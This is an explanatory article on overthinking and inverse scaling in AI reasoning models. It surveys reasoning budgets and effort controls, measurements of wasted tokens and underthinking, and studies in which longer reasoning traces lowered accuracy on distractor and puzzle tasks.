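# Overthinking in AI reasoning models, and when longer reasoning makes results worse

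## What do overthinking and inverse scaling mean for a reasoning model?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate work before it gives its final answer. Developers train models to do this because it usually raises the share of right answers on mathematics, programming and other problems with many steps. Overthinking is reasoning past the point where the benefit justifies the extra computation. The extra reasoning sometimes leaves the answer unchanged and sometimes makes it worse. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, rather than during training, and most of it goes into the intermediate work. When performance on a task falls as the reasoning gets longer, researchers call this inverse scaling in test-time compute.

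### From question to answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It produces one token at a time, and each new token depends on the question and what the model has written so far. An ordinary language model starts its answer immediately, while a reasoning model first writes a reasoning trace and then writes the answer with the trace as part of its input. The reasoning length is the number of tokens in the trace.

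According to *Thinking*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation for Claude, the model uses the trace to restate the question, try approaches, check intermediate results and abandon paths that fail. The documentation gives the example of finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The trace works through Euclid's algorithm: 1071 is twice 462 with 147 left over, 462 is three times 147 with 21 left over, and 147 is exactly seven times 21, so the answer is 21. The model needs the 147 to get to the 21, and can use it once it is written in the trace. A model that answers in a single pass has no written intermediate results to work from.

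According to OpenAI, a reasoning trace can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem. Customers pay for these tokens at the same rate as for the visible answer. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the leading models of late 2026, costs $40 per million output tokens, so a 300-token trace costs about a cent and a 30,000-token trace costs $1.20. Customers also wait while the model writes the trace.

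Comparisons of reasoning length are safest within a single model, because different models can split the same text into different numbers of tokens. According to *What's new in Claude Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's newer models produce roughly 30% more tokens for the same text than its models from before Claude Opus 4.7. A 13,000-token trace from a newer Claude model may therefore contain no more text than a 10,000-token trace from an older one.

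Outsiders can count a commercial model's reasoning tokens but mostly cannot read them. Anthropic returns at most a summary written by a different model, and OpenAI also hides the raw reasoning trace. Researchers who want to shorten a trace, edit it or study it line by line therefore work mostly with models whose weights anyone can download. Even a fully visible trace is limited evidence of how a model reached its answer. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on what happens inside these models, reports that their traces frequently omit cues that demonstrably changed the answer.

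### Why longer reasoning became a way to improve models

For several years, developers improved language models mainly by making them bigger and training them on more data, which they paid for before anyone had asked the model a question. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning, where the model attempts many problems and training makes the kinds of output that earn a reward more likely. OpenAI published two curves with the announcement, showing that accuracy on competition mathematics rose with more reinforcement learning and also with more computation spent on each question by the finished model. The second curve suggested a way to improve results after training. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, OpenAI reported 12% for its earlier model GPT-4o and 74% for o1, with one attempt at each problem.

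The Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model, R1, in January 2025 and described how it was trained. Much of the reward came from answers that a program can check. Hu and colleagues say that long traces and self-reflection emerged from this training. Nobody had to specify how long a trace should be. A reward that depends only on the final answer also doesn't penalize the model for using more tokens to reach it.

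OpenAI's announcement also reported that o1's AIME score rose from 74% to 83% when the model attempted each problem 64 times and the most common answer counted. Like a longer trace, this uses more test-time compute, but the attempts are separate, so a mistake in one cannot spread to the rest and can be outvoted. Overthinking happens within a single trace, where every token depends on the earlier ones and the model may either build on an early mistake or catch and repair it. More attempts could therefore help on the same question where a longer trace hurts, and results about one method do not carry over to the other.

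### Who decides how long the trace is

The most direct control is a reasoning budget, a limit on the length of the trace in tokens. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, accepts a budget of 128 to 32,768 tokens. Google warns in its guide for Gemini developers that the model may overshoot or undershoot the budget, although its cloud documentation describes the budget as an upper limit.

A cap on total output is a hard limit, but a crude one, because it can cut the model off mid-thought. OpenAI warns that a response can reach the cap before any visible answer appears, so the customer pays for the reasoning and gets no answer. It recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens to start with. Caps can also distort experiments, because scoring a cut-off run as wrong lowers accuracy for a reason unrelated to the quality of the reasoning.

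An effort setting is coarser than a budget because the user picks a level, such as low, medium or high. Anthropic's *Effort* lists five levels and describes them as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At a low level, the model still reasons about hard enough problems, but less than it would at a higher level. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, written for users of its programming agent, says effort also covers how many files the model reads, how much it verifies, and how far it continues before checking in with the user. So if an agent does worse at high effort than at medium, reasoning length is only one of the things that changed.

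Under adaptive thinking, the model decides whether to reason and for how long. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, it judges how complex each request is and whether deeper reasoning would improve the answer. It may answer a simple factual question without a reasoning trace, but it writes a long one for a tricky bug. In open models such as DeepSeek-R1, the model can write either another token of reasoning or a marker that closes the trace at each step. Training shapes this choice as it does any other prediction.

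Anthropic went from the first of these arrangements to the last in about a year. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, takes a reasoning budget and rejects a request for adaptive thinking, while Claude Fable 5.2 accepts adaptive thinking and rejects a budget. Basu Mallick and Schmid (2025), in *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3*, announced a similar change at Google, where coarse thinking levels replaced budgets as the recommended control. The table compares some current models with two older ones.

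| Model | Can the user switch reasoning off? | Can the user set a reasoning budget? | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | No | No | Effort, high by default |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | No | No | Effort, medium by default |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | No | No, only a cap on total output | Effort |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | No, the lowest level is "low" | Accepted, but Google advises against it | Thinking level, medium by default |
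| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | Yes | Budget, with effort alongside |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | Yes, up to 24,576 tokens | Budget |

Cheaper models more often let users turn reasoning off. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna can run without reasoning, but GPT-6 Astra cannot.

Anthropic describes adaptive thinking as always on in Claude Fable 5.2. The model can still skip reasoning on a simple request, but the user cannot take that choice away from it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* reports that the previous version usually complied with an instruction such as "answer directly without deliberating", but that in the company's tests such an instruction did not stop Fable 5.2 from reasoning when effort was set to medium or above. The user's only remaining control is the effort setting, which makes the model inclined to reason more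 or less but still leaves the decision to the model. The quality of the model's judgement therefore matters much more than it did when users set a numerical reasoning budget.

Anthropic and OpenAI do not recommend always using more reasoning. Anthropic says that most of Fable 5.2's gains come at high effort or below, and that gains above that level are uneven. It also warns that the maximum setting on the older Claude Opus 4.7 can lead to overthinking on some tasks, including those that need structured output. OpenAI recommends its second-highest level only when the customer's own tests show a clear benefit. The companies give no measurements with these rules of thumb. Still, they charge by the token, so they have little commercial reason to discourage customers from using more.

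### Three claims under one word

"Overthinking" can mean that a model's extra reasoning is wasted, that it lowers accuracy, or that it changes behaviour for the worse. Writers often confuse these claims, but they are worth separating because each needs its own kind of evidence. Hu and colleagues, for example, introduce the term for reasoning so long that performance degrades. Under the same heading, they then describe models that write tens or even hundreds of times more text than a non-reasoning model on trivial problems, for a marginal gain. That extra text is mostly wasted, but it doesn't lower accuracy.

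A researcher can show waste by stopping a trace at earlier and earlier points, asking for the answer each time, and seeing how soon the model had reached its final answer. The stock example of waste is a model that spends hundreds of tokens on "2 plus 3". Waste is harder to identify when the model is checking its work, because a check that finds no error can look wasted in hindsight. Suppose a model spends 500 tokens on a check that finds an error one time in twenty. The check changes nothing in the other nineteen runs, yet it may have been worth doing in all twenty. Counting every token after the right answer first appears therefore overstates the waste. Researchers should instead weigh the improvement the model could expect from more work against the compute and time that work would take, which is the idea behind the value of computation.

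To show that longer reasoning lowers accuracy, researchers have to test the same model on questions with known answers at several reasoning lengths, with enough repeated runs to separate a trend from luck. They have to set the length themselves, because sorting answers by the length the model chose is not enough. Hu and colleagues note that wrong answers often come with longer traces than right ones, but hard questions produce both long traces and wrong answers, so this pattern would appear even if every extra token helped. The shape of the curve also matters. The studies in the survey mostly find an inverted U, in which accuracy rises with length, peaks, and then declines. Accuracy may peak at 20,000 tokens on one task and fall from the first tokens on another, and only the second result is a case against using reasoning at all.

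Claims about behaviour have no answer key, so someone must first define the undesirable conduct, such as complying with a harmful request, and then measure how often it occurs at each length. A trace ten times as long has ten times as many places for a troubling sentence to appear, even if the model's inclinations are unchanged, so counting such sentences proves little. The model's final answer or action is better evidence. In work reviewed by Hu and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues forced models to shorten their traces and found that the answers could become less harmful. Because the researchers changed the length, this result bears on whether longer reasoning makes behaviour worse. Other studies in the survey found that traces were less safe than the final answers that followed them, but this doesn't show how length affects safety.

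None of these claims implies another. A model can waste thousands of tokens with no harm beyond the added cost. It can also become both more accurate and worse behaved if longer reasoning makes it better at everything, including things it should refuse. The opposite error is underthinking, in which the model stops or drops a line of thought when more work on it would have helped. Developers who shorten reasoning traces to reduce waste may cause underthinking.

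### Inverse scaling before reasoning models

The phrase "inverse scaling" is older than o1. By 2020 researchers had established that language models improve predictably as developers add data, computation and parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. "Inverse scaling" referred to the exceptions, tasks on which larger models do worse. Ian McKenzie and colleagues ran a public contest to find such tasks and described 11 of them in *Inverse Scaling* (2023). In one, the model must write a quotation that ends in the word "heavy", starting from "Absence makes the heart grow". Larger models have learned the proverb better, so they more often write "fonder" instead of "heavy".

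Some of those exceptions disappeared when Jason Wei and colleagues tested the same 11 tasks on models trained with about five times as much computation. On six of the tasks, performance that had been declining began to rise again. An inverse trend found in one range of models may therefore not hold as new models extend that range.

In 2025 Aryo Gema and colleagues applied the term "inverse scaling", previously used for model size, to the length of a model's reasoning. A drop in accuracy is more puzzling here because the comparison is between runs of the same model on the same question, rather than between different models. If a long trace continues a short one, the model could still give the answer it would have given at the shorter length. If accuracy falls anyway, something in the later tokens has led the model away from a better answer. But a model given a larger budget or a higher effort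 setting at the outset may write a different trace from the first token, in which case a drop in accuracy doesn't show that the extra length caused it.

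## Do reasoning models match their effort to the difficulty of the problem?

Reasoning models match their effort to the difficulty of the problem only loosely. They write longer traces for harder problems, but on easy problems they often keep reasoning long after they have the answer. On very hard problems, some models write less than they do on moderately hard ones.

*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) defines a problem's difficulty for a given model as the least reasoning that model needs to answer correctly. By this definition, the same problem can be easy for one model and hard for another, and any reasoning beyond that minimum is surplus. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found that the best reasoning budget on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems in five difficulty levels, was about 1,000 tokens for the easiest level and 7,500 for the hardest.

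### Thirteen solutions to one sum

*Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known measurements of wasted reasoning, taken from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model from Alibaba. Asked "what is the answer of 2 plus 3?", reasoning models used about twenty times as many tokens as conventional models (1,953% more). QwQ reached the answer after 39 tokens but wrote 901 in total, arriving at 5 thirteen times. After its first answer, it split the sum into smaller steps, counted objects, checked by subtraction, and converted the numbers into binary and Roman numerals.

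To find out how typical this was, the researchers ran both models on MATH500 and two easier sets, ASDIV (2,305 elementary-school word problems) and GSM8K (1,319 somewhat harder ones). Another language model split each response into "solutions", stretches of text that contain an explicit answer.

| Test set | Model | Accuracy | Solutions per response | Tokens per response | Outcome efficiency | Process efficiency |
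|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASDIV | QwQ-32B-Preview | 96.9% | 3.5 | 742 | 41.9% | 66.5% |
| ASDIV | DeepSeek-R1 | 97.1% | 4.5 | 845 | 45.9% | 64.3% |
| GSM8K | QwQ-32B-Preview | 94.8% | 3.1 | 773 | 50.7% | 67.6% |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 4.3 | 1,056 | 48.9% | 62.0% |
| MATH500 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 93.0% | 3.2 | 2,408 | 52.3% | 71.2% |
| MATH500 | DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 4.3 | 2,704 | 51.0% | 66.2% |

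Responses were about three times as long on the harder MATH500 as on ASDIV, so the models did respond to difficulty. But the extra length came from longer solutions, and the number of solutions fell slightly as problems got harder. Within MATH500, QwQ averaged 3.7 solutions per problem on the two easiest levels and 3.0 on the two hardest, and R1 averaged 4.6 and 3.9. Both models therefore re-solved easy problems more often, even though a second attempt is less likely to find a mistake there.

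The repeated solutions rarely corrected a wrong answer. In more than 92% of the responses that reached a correct answer at some point, the first solution was already correct. On ASDIV, QwQ's first solution took 287 tokens on average, 38.7% of the response. The 92% figure excludes responses that never reached a correct answer, and it comes from test sets on which both models score above 90%, so it doesn't show how much a second attempt helps on problems the model usually fails.

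Chen and colleagues turned this into a measure they call outcome efficiency. For each problem, take the tokens up to the first correct answer (u) and divide by all the tokens in the response (T). Count the problem as zero if no solution in the response is correct, and average over all N problems:

outcome efficiency = (1/N) × Σ σᵢ · uᵢ / Tᵢ

Here σᵢ is 1 if at least one solution to problem i is correct and 0 otherwise. For "2 plus 3", QwQ's score is 39/901, or 4.3%. A conventional model that writes a single solution has a score equal to its accuracy, so Llama-3.3-70B gets 95.6% on ASDIV.

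Outcome efficiency counts wrong answers as zero, so a low score can reflect failure as well as wasted reasoning. QwQ scores 38.4% on the 2024 AIME competition, lower than on ASDIV, mainly because it gets more than half of the AIME problems wrong. The measure also treats every check after the first correct answer as worthless. Any count of this kind has that problem, because it relies on knowing in hindsight which answer was correct.

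Repeated solutions could be useful if they approach a problem in different ways. Process efficiency measures the share of tokens in solutions that use a method the model has not already tried in the same response, whether or not the answer is right. QwQ's thirteen solutions to "2 plus 3" used seven methods and had a process efficiency of 35.8%. Across the test sets, the second solution often repeated the first one's method, and the third was more likely to use a new one.

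Chen and colleagues then trained QwQ on its own shorter answers. They sampled ten responses to each training problem, threw out the wrong ones, and cut the rest off after the second correct solution. They trained the model to prefer the shortest of these to its longest full response. In their introduction they report 48.6% fewer tokens on MATH500 with accuracy maintained, but their results table shows a fall from 2,408 to 1,331 tokens, or 44.7%. The 48.6% figure matches the table's result for ASDIV. Accuracy fell from 93.0% to 92.8% on MATH500 and from 46.7% to 43.3% on the AIME, where the difference is one problem out of 30.

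A stricter version of the training kept only the first correct solution. It cut MATH500 responses to 1,016 tokens, and accuracy fell to 91.0%, a loss of about nine problems in 500. This small drop suggests that one check was useful but most of the others were not.

### Simple questions in other subjects

Arithmetic might be a special case, since developers train reasoning models heavily on mathematics. *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 33 models on 1,327 simple questions from 72 domains and 133 easy mathematics problems. A typical question is how many centimetres long a one-metre steel rod is. Most of the reasoning models used more than 1,300 tokens on such a question, and Magistral Small, from the French company Mistral, used over 3,300.

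Token use varied widely between developers. OpenAI's o3 used 235 tokens and its open model GPT-OSS-120B used 154, about a tenth of what Alibaba's Qwen3 models used, with similar accuracy. A model can therefore be trained to reason without giving long answers to easy questions.

Aggarwal and colleagues kept a question only if a conventional model, Llama-4-Maverick, answered it correctly in all eight attempts. Reasoning had little room to improve on that, so the test is good for measuring waste, but it doesn't measure how often people ask such easy questions. Claude Sonnet 4 still improved slightly, from 97.4% without reasoning to 99.3% with it, using about 700 tokens per question. Whether preventing about two errors per hundred questions justifies using 70,000 tokens depends on what the answers are for.

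The benchmark also has a hard half, with logic, graph and game problems and competition mathematics on which a small reasoning model beats a much larger conventional one. To get a high overall score, a model must be both brief on the easy half and accurate on the hard half. o3 scored highest, at 71.1%. Most of the methods Aggarwal and colleagues tried for shortening traces also lowered accuracy on the hard half, by up to 13 points.

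The models often responded to features other than difficulty. They wrote more for engineering questions than for history questions, and more when the answer was a number, with no matching gain in accuracy. Adding irrelevant options to a multiple-choice question lengthened the reasoning by about 42 tokens per option. Hu and colleagues describe a related finding by Palod and colleagues that trace length often reflects how closely a problem resembles the training data rather than how much computation it needs. A model that relies on such cues would appear to match its effort to difficulty on a familiar benchmark, where hard problems also look hard, but not elsewhere.

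Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts*, varied difficulty more directly. They compared models with reasoning on and off, and found that on simple queries the reasoning versions took five to twenty times as long for little or no gain. They also built a ladder of five levels of date arithmetic. The results for Qwen3-235B, the largest model they tested, show where reasoning began to pay:

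| Level of date arithmetic | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Words without reasoning | Words with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.9% | 99.4% | 71 | 261 |
| 2 | 95.5% | 97.6% | 114 | 680 |
| 3 | 32.2% | 52.5% | 309 | 2,486 |
| 4 | 14.6% | 47.8% | 335 | 2,844 |
| 5 | 8.7% | 45.4% | 324 | 3,336 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning is useful only in a narrow middle range of difficulty, because harder tasks exceed what the model can represent. Their results show little benefit on easy tasks, but give less support to the claim about hard ones. Reasoning adds two to four points on the two easiest levels, where the model writes at most several hundred extra words. The gain keeps growing with difficulty and reaches 37 points at the hardest level, although the model still gets most of those questions wrong.

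*Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested 53 models on basic tasks such as sorting, adding and averaging lists of numbers. Among newer commercial models, GPT-5 and OpenAI's o-series gained no accuracy when the effort setting went from low to medium to high. The researchers also report that reasoning models use about 18 times as many tokens as standard ones. That ratio matches a single pair of Microsoft models. Phi-4 averaged 379 tokens and 78.9% accuracy, while its reasoning version, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, averaged 6,781 tokens and 69.5%. The Qwen3 models averaged around 3,000 tokens.

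### Questions that cannot be answered

A question with a missing fact is easy in a different way, because the right response is just to point out the gap, which no calculation can fill. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, made 582 such questions by deleting one necessary number from GSM8K problems, and compared each with its original. They counted a model as abstaining if it identified the gap and either declined to answer or asked for the missing information.

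DeepSeek-R1 averaged 1,226 tokens on intact problems and 3,246 on problems with a missing premise, and it abstained on only 16.5% of those with a missing premise. GPT-4o, which does not write a reasoning trace, used about 200 tokens on both kinds and abstained on 46.9% of those with a missing premise. In their traces, reasoning models often noted the missing premise early, but instead of stopping, they kept returning to the question and guessing what the user might have meant, which may explain why the extra length didn't help.

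Reasoning does not always have this effect. OpenAI's o1 also wrote more than twice as much on the broken problems, but it abstained on 55.7% of them, more often than any conventional model in the comparison. On a harder set made from competition problems, most reasoning and conventional models usually missed the gap. The result is best taken as evidence about how developers trained particular models, mostly open ones, in 2024 and early 2025.

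### Long traces that drop good ideas

A model that underthinks may start on a workable approach, write "alternatively", and never return to it. Its responses can still be long. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which popularized the term "underthinking", examined what QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1 wrote when they failed hard problems. On the 2024 AIME, wrong responses contained 225% more tokens than right ones and switched between lines of thought 418% more often.

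Hard problems could produce the same pattern without any underthinking, because a model that can't find a workable approach would also keep switching. Wang and colleagues therefore checked whether the abandoned thoughts could have led to the correct answer. They gave each thought, along with the correct answer, to two other reasoning models, and counted the thought as correct if either model reported full confidence that it could lead to that answer. More than 70% of the wrong responses contained at least one correct thought.

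That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the judges wrongly approved about 18% of incorrect thoughts in a test where the researchers knew which were correct. If such errors were independent, a response with six incorrect thoughts would have about a 70% chance of having at least one approved, and one response in the paper contains 25 thoughts. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers made QwQ less likely to produce the words that mark a switch between thoughts, without retraining it. Accuracy rose on the hard test sets, so at least some of the dropped ideas must have been worth pursuing.

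The underthinking score is a counterpart to outcome efficiency that covers only wrong responses. It measures the share of tokens that come after the first correct thought. In one example, the first thought would have led to the correct answer. It ended at token 411 of 7,681, so the score is 1 − 411/7,681, or 94.6%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 65.4% on the hardest MATH500 problems and 37.0% on the AIME.

In the 7,681-token failure, the model needed to spend more of those tokens on its first idea. A model can use too much computation in total and still use too little on the step that matters. A developer who looked only at the token count would class this failure as overthinking and might respond by shortening the trace.

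### Less effort on the hardest puzzles

The most disputed finding concerns the hardest problems. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study from Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) used puzzles whose size they could increase one step at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The other puzzles involved jumping checkers, stacking blocks, and ferrying pairs of people across a river.

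On small puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones, much as Chen and colleagues would predict. On medium puzzles, the correct solution came late in the reasoning trace. On large puzzles, every model's accuracy fell to zero, and near that point the traces began to shorten, although the models had up to 64,000 tokens available. Trace length fell most steeply in OpenAI's o3-mini and less so in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shojaee and colleagues took this decline as a sign of a basic limit on how reasoning models scale.

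Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, blamed the experiment. Some of the river puzzles were impossible, because a boat for three can't get six or more pairs across, but the study still scored models as failing them. Lawsen argued that on the Tower of Hanoi, models were choosing not to write out very long lists of moves. In one replication, a model wrote that "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". When asked instead for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, several models succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen admits running too few trials for a firm result.

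Shojaee and colleagues accepted part of this. A later version of their paper drops the river puzzles with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi with more than 12 disks. They also point out that the models failed well before either problem arose. Accuracy on the river puzzle mostly collapsed at three pairs, which takes 11 moves. The Tower of Hanoi with eight disks takes 255 moves, or roughly 2,500 tokens by Lawsen's own estimate of ten per move, and the first illegal move typically came at around move 40. Cutting the answer short to save space does not explain an illegal move. The program test shows that the models know the standard algorithm, but knowing it is easier than carrying it out by hand for hundreds of steps.

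So the finding that accuracy collapses largely holds up despite the criticism, at least for these models working without tools. The drop in effort is harder to interpret. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) interprets it as a sign that the models implicitly recognized they could not finish. If that is right, stopping early was sensible, because more tokens would not have helped. It would count as underthinking only if continuing would have raised accuracy, and the drop in token counts doesn't show whether it would have.

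Some newer models also use fewer tokens on the hardest problems. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) reports how many tokens six models used on mathematics problems at four levels of difficulty, from 0 (easiest) to 3 (hardest). Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 84,300 tokens at level 0 to 73,900 at level 3, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 26,800 to 19,900. GPT 5.4 Pro rose to 51,200 at level 1 and then fell to 26,900 at level 3. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 used slightly more on the hardest problems. The decline in Claude and Gemini remains when only failed runs are counted, so quick successes do not explain it. Models switched strategy more often per thousand tokens as problems got harder, which fits the paper's interpretation that they give up on each approach sooner.

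### Do the models of late 2026 still waste effort on easy problems?

Recent papers still find a lot of wasted reasoning, but in older or smaller models. In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) stopped each reasoning trace at many points along its length and sampled 16 answers from every point. On average, 64.3% of the reasoning came after accuracy had first reached its maximum. This share was again larger on the easier MATH500 problems (78.8%) than on the AIME problems (57.2%).

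The overall figure should be interpreted with care because the researchers' formula places the best point of a trace that never leads to a correct answer at the very start, and so counts the whole trace as waste. This matters little on MATH500, where the models usually succeed, and more on the harder sets. The six models were GPT-OSS-20B, two Qwen3 models and three small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, none with more than about 32 billion parameters. Their results varied widely. On MATH500, the surplus was 45% for GPT-OSS-20B and 92% for the larger Qwen3 model.

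The closest evidence on current frontier models comes from spatial puzzles. *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon on 125 tasks solved by clicking and dragging on a screen. The stronger models did not think more than the weaker ones overall, but they devoted more of their thinking to the hard tasks, as we would expect if they matched effort to difficulty better. However, this result concerns relative effort on puzzles that even GPT-6 Astra fails a quarter of the time. It doesn't show how many tokens such a model spends on very easy problems, such as simple sums.

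Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.2 can skip reasoning on simple requests, which suggests that the worst of the waste may be gone, but none of these studies tested this. Outsiders could test it by running a set of easy questions like the one Aggarwal and colleagues built, because the companies report token counts even though they hide the reasoning traces.

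## On which tasks does accuracy fall as reasoning gets longer?

Accuracy falls on some tasks that include tempting but irrelevant material. It also falls on logic puzzles when no reasoning length is set and the model writes an unusually long trace. On ordinary school arithmetic, longer reasoning mostly wastes tokens without lowering accuracy. The main evidence comes from *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), a study from an Anthropic fellowship programme that was later published in a journal with extra experiments. The researchers built or picked tasks to bring out failures, so their results show that such tasks exist, but not how common they are.

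### Three ways to get traces of different lengths

The researchers tested nine models from the first half of 2025: Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4; OpenAI's o3-mini, o4-mini and o3; Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B; and DeepSeek-R1. They varied the length of the models' reasoning traces in three ways.

In the controlled overthinking setup, the researchers used prompts to control how long Claude and the open models reasoned. Each prompt included a budget of up to 16,384 tokens, a phrase such as "think harder", and the instruction "YOU MUST USE ALL OF YOUR THINKING TOKENS". For the OpenAI models, they used the low, medium and high effort settings instead. They ran every question three times at each budget. No model hit its budget exactly, but all of them wrote more when prompted to, so the researchers plotted accuracy against the average length the models produced. They also ran Claude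 and the open models with reasoning off. OpenAI's models don't allow that, so their curves start at low effort.

In the natural overthinking setup, the prompt asks only for step-by-step thinking, and the model determines how long it reasons. The researchers collected five answers to each question, ranked them from the shortest reasoning trace to the longest, and compared accuracy across the ranks. Every question contributes one answer to each rank, so hard questions can't be overrepresented among the longest answers, but the researchers still don't control the length.

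The third setup, cautioned overthinking, tests whether the capital letters are the cause. It uses the same budgets, but the prompt adds that the model doesn't have to use all of its tokens. The researchers ran this version on the Claude and OpenAI models.

The researchers estimated the token counts of Claude's traces with an OpenAI tokenizer, a program that splits text into tokens. They also ran a compressed copy of DeepSeek-R1, which may perform somewhat worse than the original. Both choices affect comparisons between models.

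### Counting two pieces of fruit

In the simplest task, the model has to count two things. In one example from Gema and colleagues, you have an apple and an orange, a friend gives you a riddle saying there is a 61% probability that they are exactly a Red Delicious apple and a Navel orange, and the model must say how many fruits you have. The answer to every question in the set is 2. The researchers generated 2,500 of these questions, each with one to five mathematical distractors, and another 2,500 that used Python code as the distraction. In one of the Python questions, the friend runs a line of code that evaluates to 1 and says it has something to do with the fruits.

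With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 correctly answered nearly all the questions with mathematical distractors. As its reasoning grew longer, its accuracy fell to about 85–90% in both the controlled and natural setups. With Python distractors, it fell further, to about 80% in the controlled setup. Sonnet 3.7 lost accuracy with even one mathematical distractor, while the two Claude 4 models lost accuracy only with several.

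One question shows how a reasoning trace goes wrong. In it, you have a board game and a video game. There is a 13% probability that they are imported, and a 61% probability that one came from a friend and the other from the friend's friend. The friend also says that you are very unlikely to have more than 38 games and that the number is very probably even. With reasoning off, Opus 4 answered 2, noting that 2 is even and well below 38.

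With a budget of 16,384 tokens, the model answered 26. It first lists the two games, and its trace soon includes a statement that the problem is simpler than the model is making it. Then it returns to the percentages, treats their precision as a sign of some deeper relationship, and looks for an even number below 38 that it can connect to them, arriving at 13 × 2 = 26. Later it goes back to the plain reading, two games, and describes it as satisfying every condition, but drops it again because the word "calculate" seems to call for arithmetic. The final answer justifies 26 on the grounds that it is even and less than 38, which is also true of 2.

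The model reached the right answer at least twice and then abandoned it. Gema and colleagues report the same pattern in other traces, where the model gets distracted, returns to the simple answer, and gets distracted again. They also point out that trying to use every piece of information in the prompt may often be a good habit. People seldom mention percentages for no reason, and a friend who says the code has something to do with the fruits is misleading the model, but nothing in the prompt supports an answer of 26.

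The other developers' models behaved differently. On the mathematical distractors, o3 and o3-mini stayed almost perfect at every length, possibly in part because their reasoning traces were much shorter. On the Python distractors, OpenAI's models improved with more reasoning in the controlled setup, but they started with low accuracy and remained less accurate than Opus 4 even after its decline.

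The paper's most striking drop was in DeepSeek-R1, whose accuracy on questions with five mathematical distractors fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest in the natural setup. In the controlled setup, where the prompt told it to write more, its accuracy showed no clear trend. A model can therefore be much less accurate on its longest answers without getting worse when it is asked to write more.

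Telling the models that they did not have to use the whole budget made little difference on the mathematical version, where all three Claude models still lost accuracy as the budget grew. On the Python version, it reduced Opus 4's losses but did not eliminate them. The instruction to use every token therefore cannot fully explain the drop in accuracy.

The kind of distraction mattered too. The harmful distractors contained numbers or code, which gave the model something to calculate with. The researchers also tried sentences about cognitive biases, philosophical remarks about perceiving the essence of an apple, and claims that most language models believe there are four items. These barely affected Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3, whose accuracy fell by at most about two percentage points, so irrelevant text alone is evidently not enough to cause the failure.

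### Easy questions that look like famous puzzles

Many traces suggested that models judge a question's difficulty by its appearance. To test this, the researchers wrote 812 trivial questions in the style of well-known paradoxes. One imitates the birthday paradox, in which a group of only 23 people has a better-than-even chance of including a shared birthday. It gives a 50.7% chance that at least two of the n people in a room share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is 1. Google DeepMind once put a similar question on a recruitment page to catch applicants who were using language models.

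In both setups, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 did worse on these questions as they reasoned longer. In their traces, they often start by naming the paradox and then apply the standard solution to it, although nobody had asked for that.

Extra distractors raised accuracy here, most of all for o3, which is the reverse of what happened with the fruit. Gema and colleagues explain that the added sentences make the paradox harder to recognize, so the model looks at what the question actually asks. If they are right, o3's weakness on this task has more to do with recognition than with length, and its accuracy did stay fairly steady across the lengths it chose for itself. The result fits the finding by Aggarwal and colleagues that models write more in response to surface features of a question, such as a numerical answer, although here the surface feature also affects whether the answer is right.

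### Predicting students' grades

The third task uses a public data set instead of a riddle. The model predicts the grades of 500 students, on a scale from 0 to 10, from each student's stress level and the hours a day they spend studying, sleeping, socializing and so on. The researchers tested the model on each student with no examples in the prompt, and again with eight or sixteen other students and their grades as examples.

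Without examples in the prompt, longer reasoning increased the error of Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 in the controlled setup. One student, whose true grade was 7.3, studied 6.2 hours a day, slept 6.4 and spent 9 hours on physical activity. Opus 4 predicted a grade of 7.2 with reasoning off, 6.7 with a budget of 1,024 tokens and 5 with a budget of 16,384. With the largest budget, it focused on exhaustion from nine hours of exercise and too little sleep.

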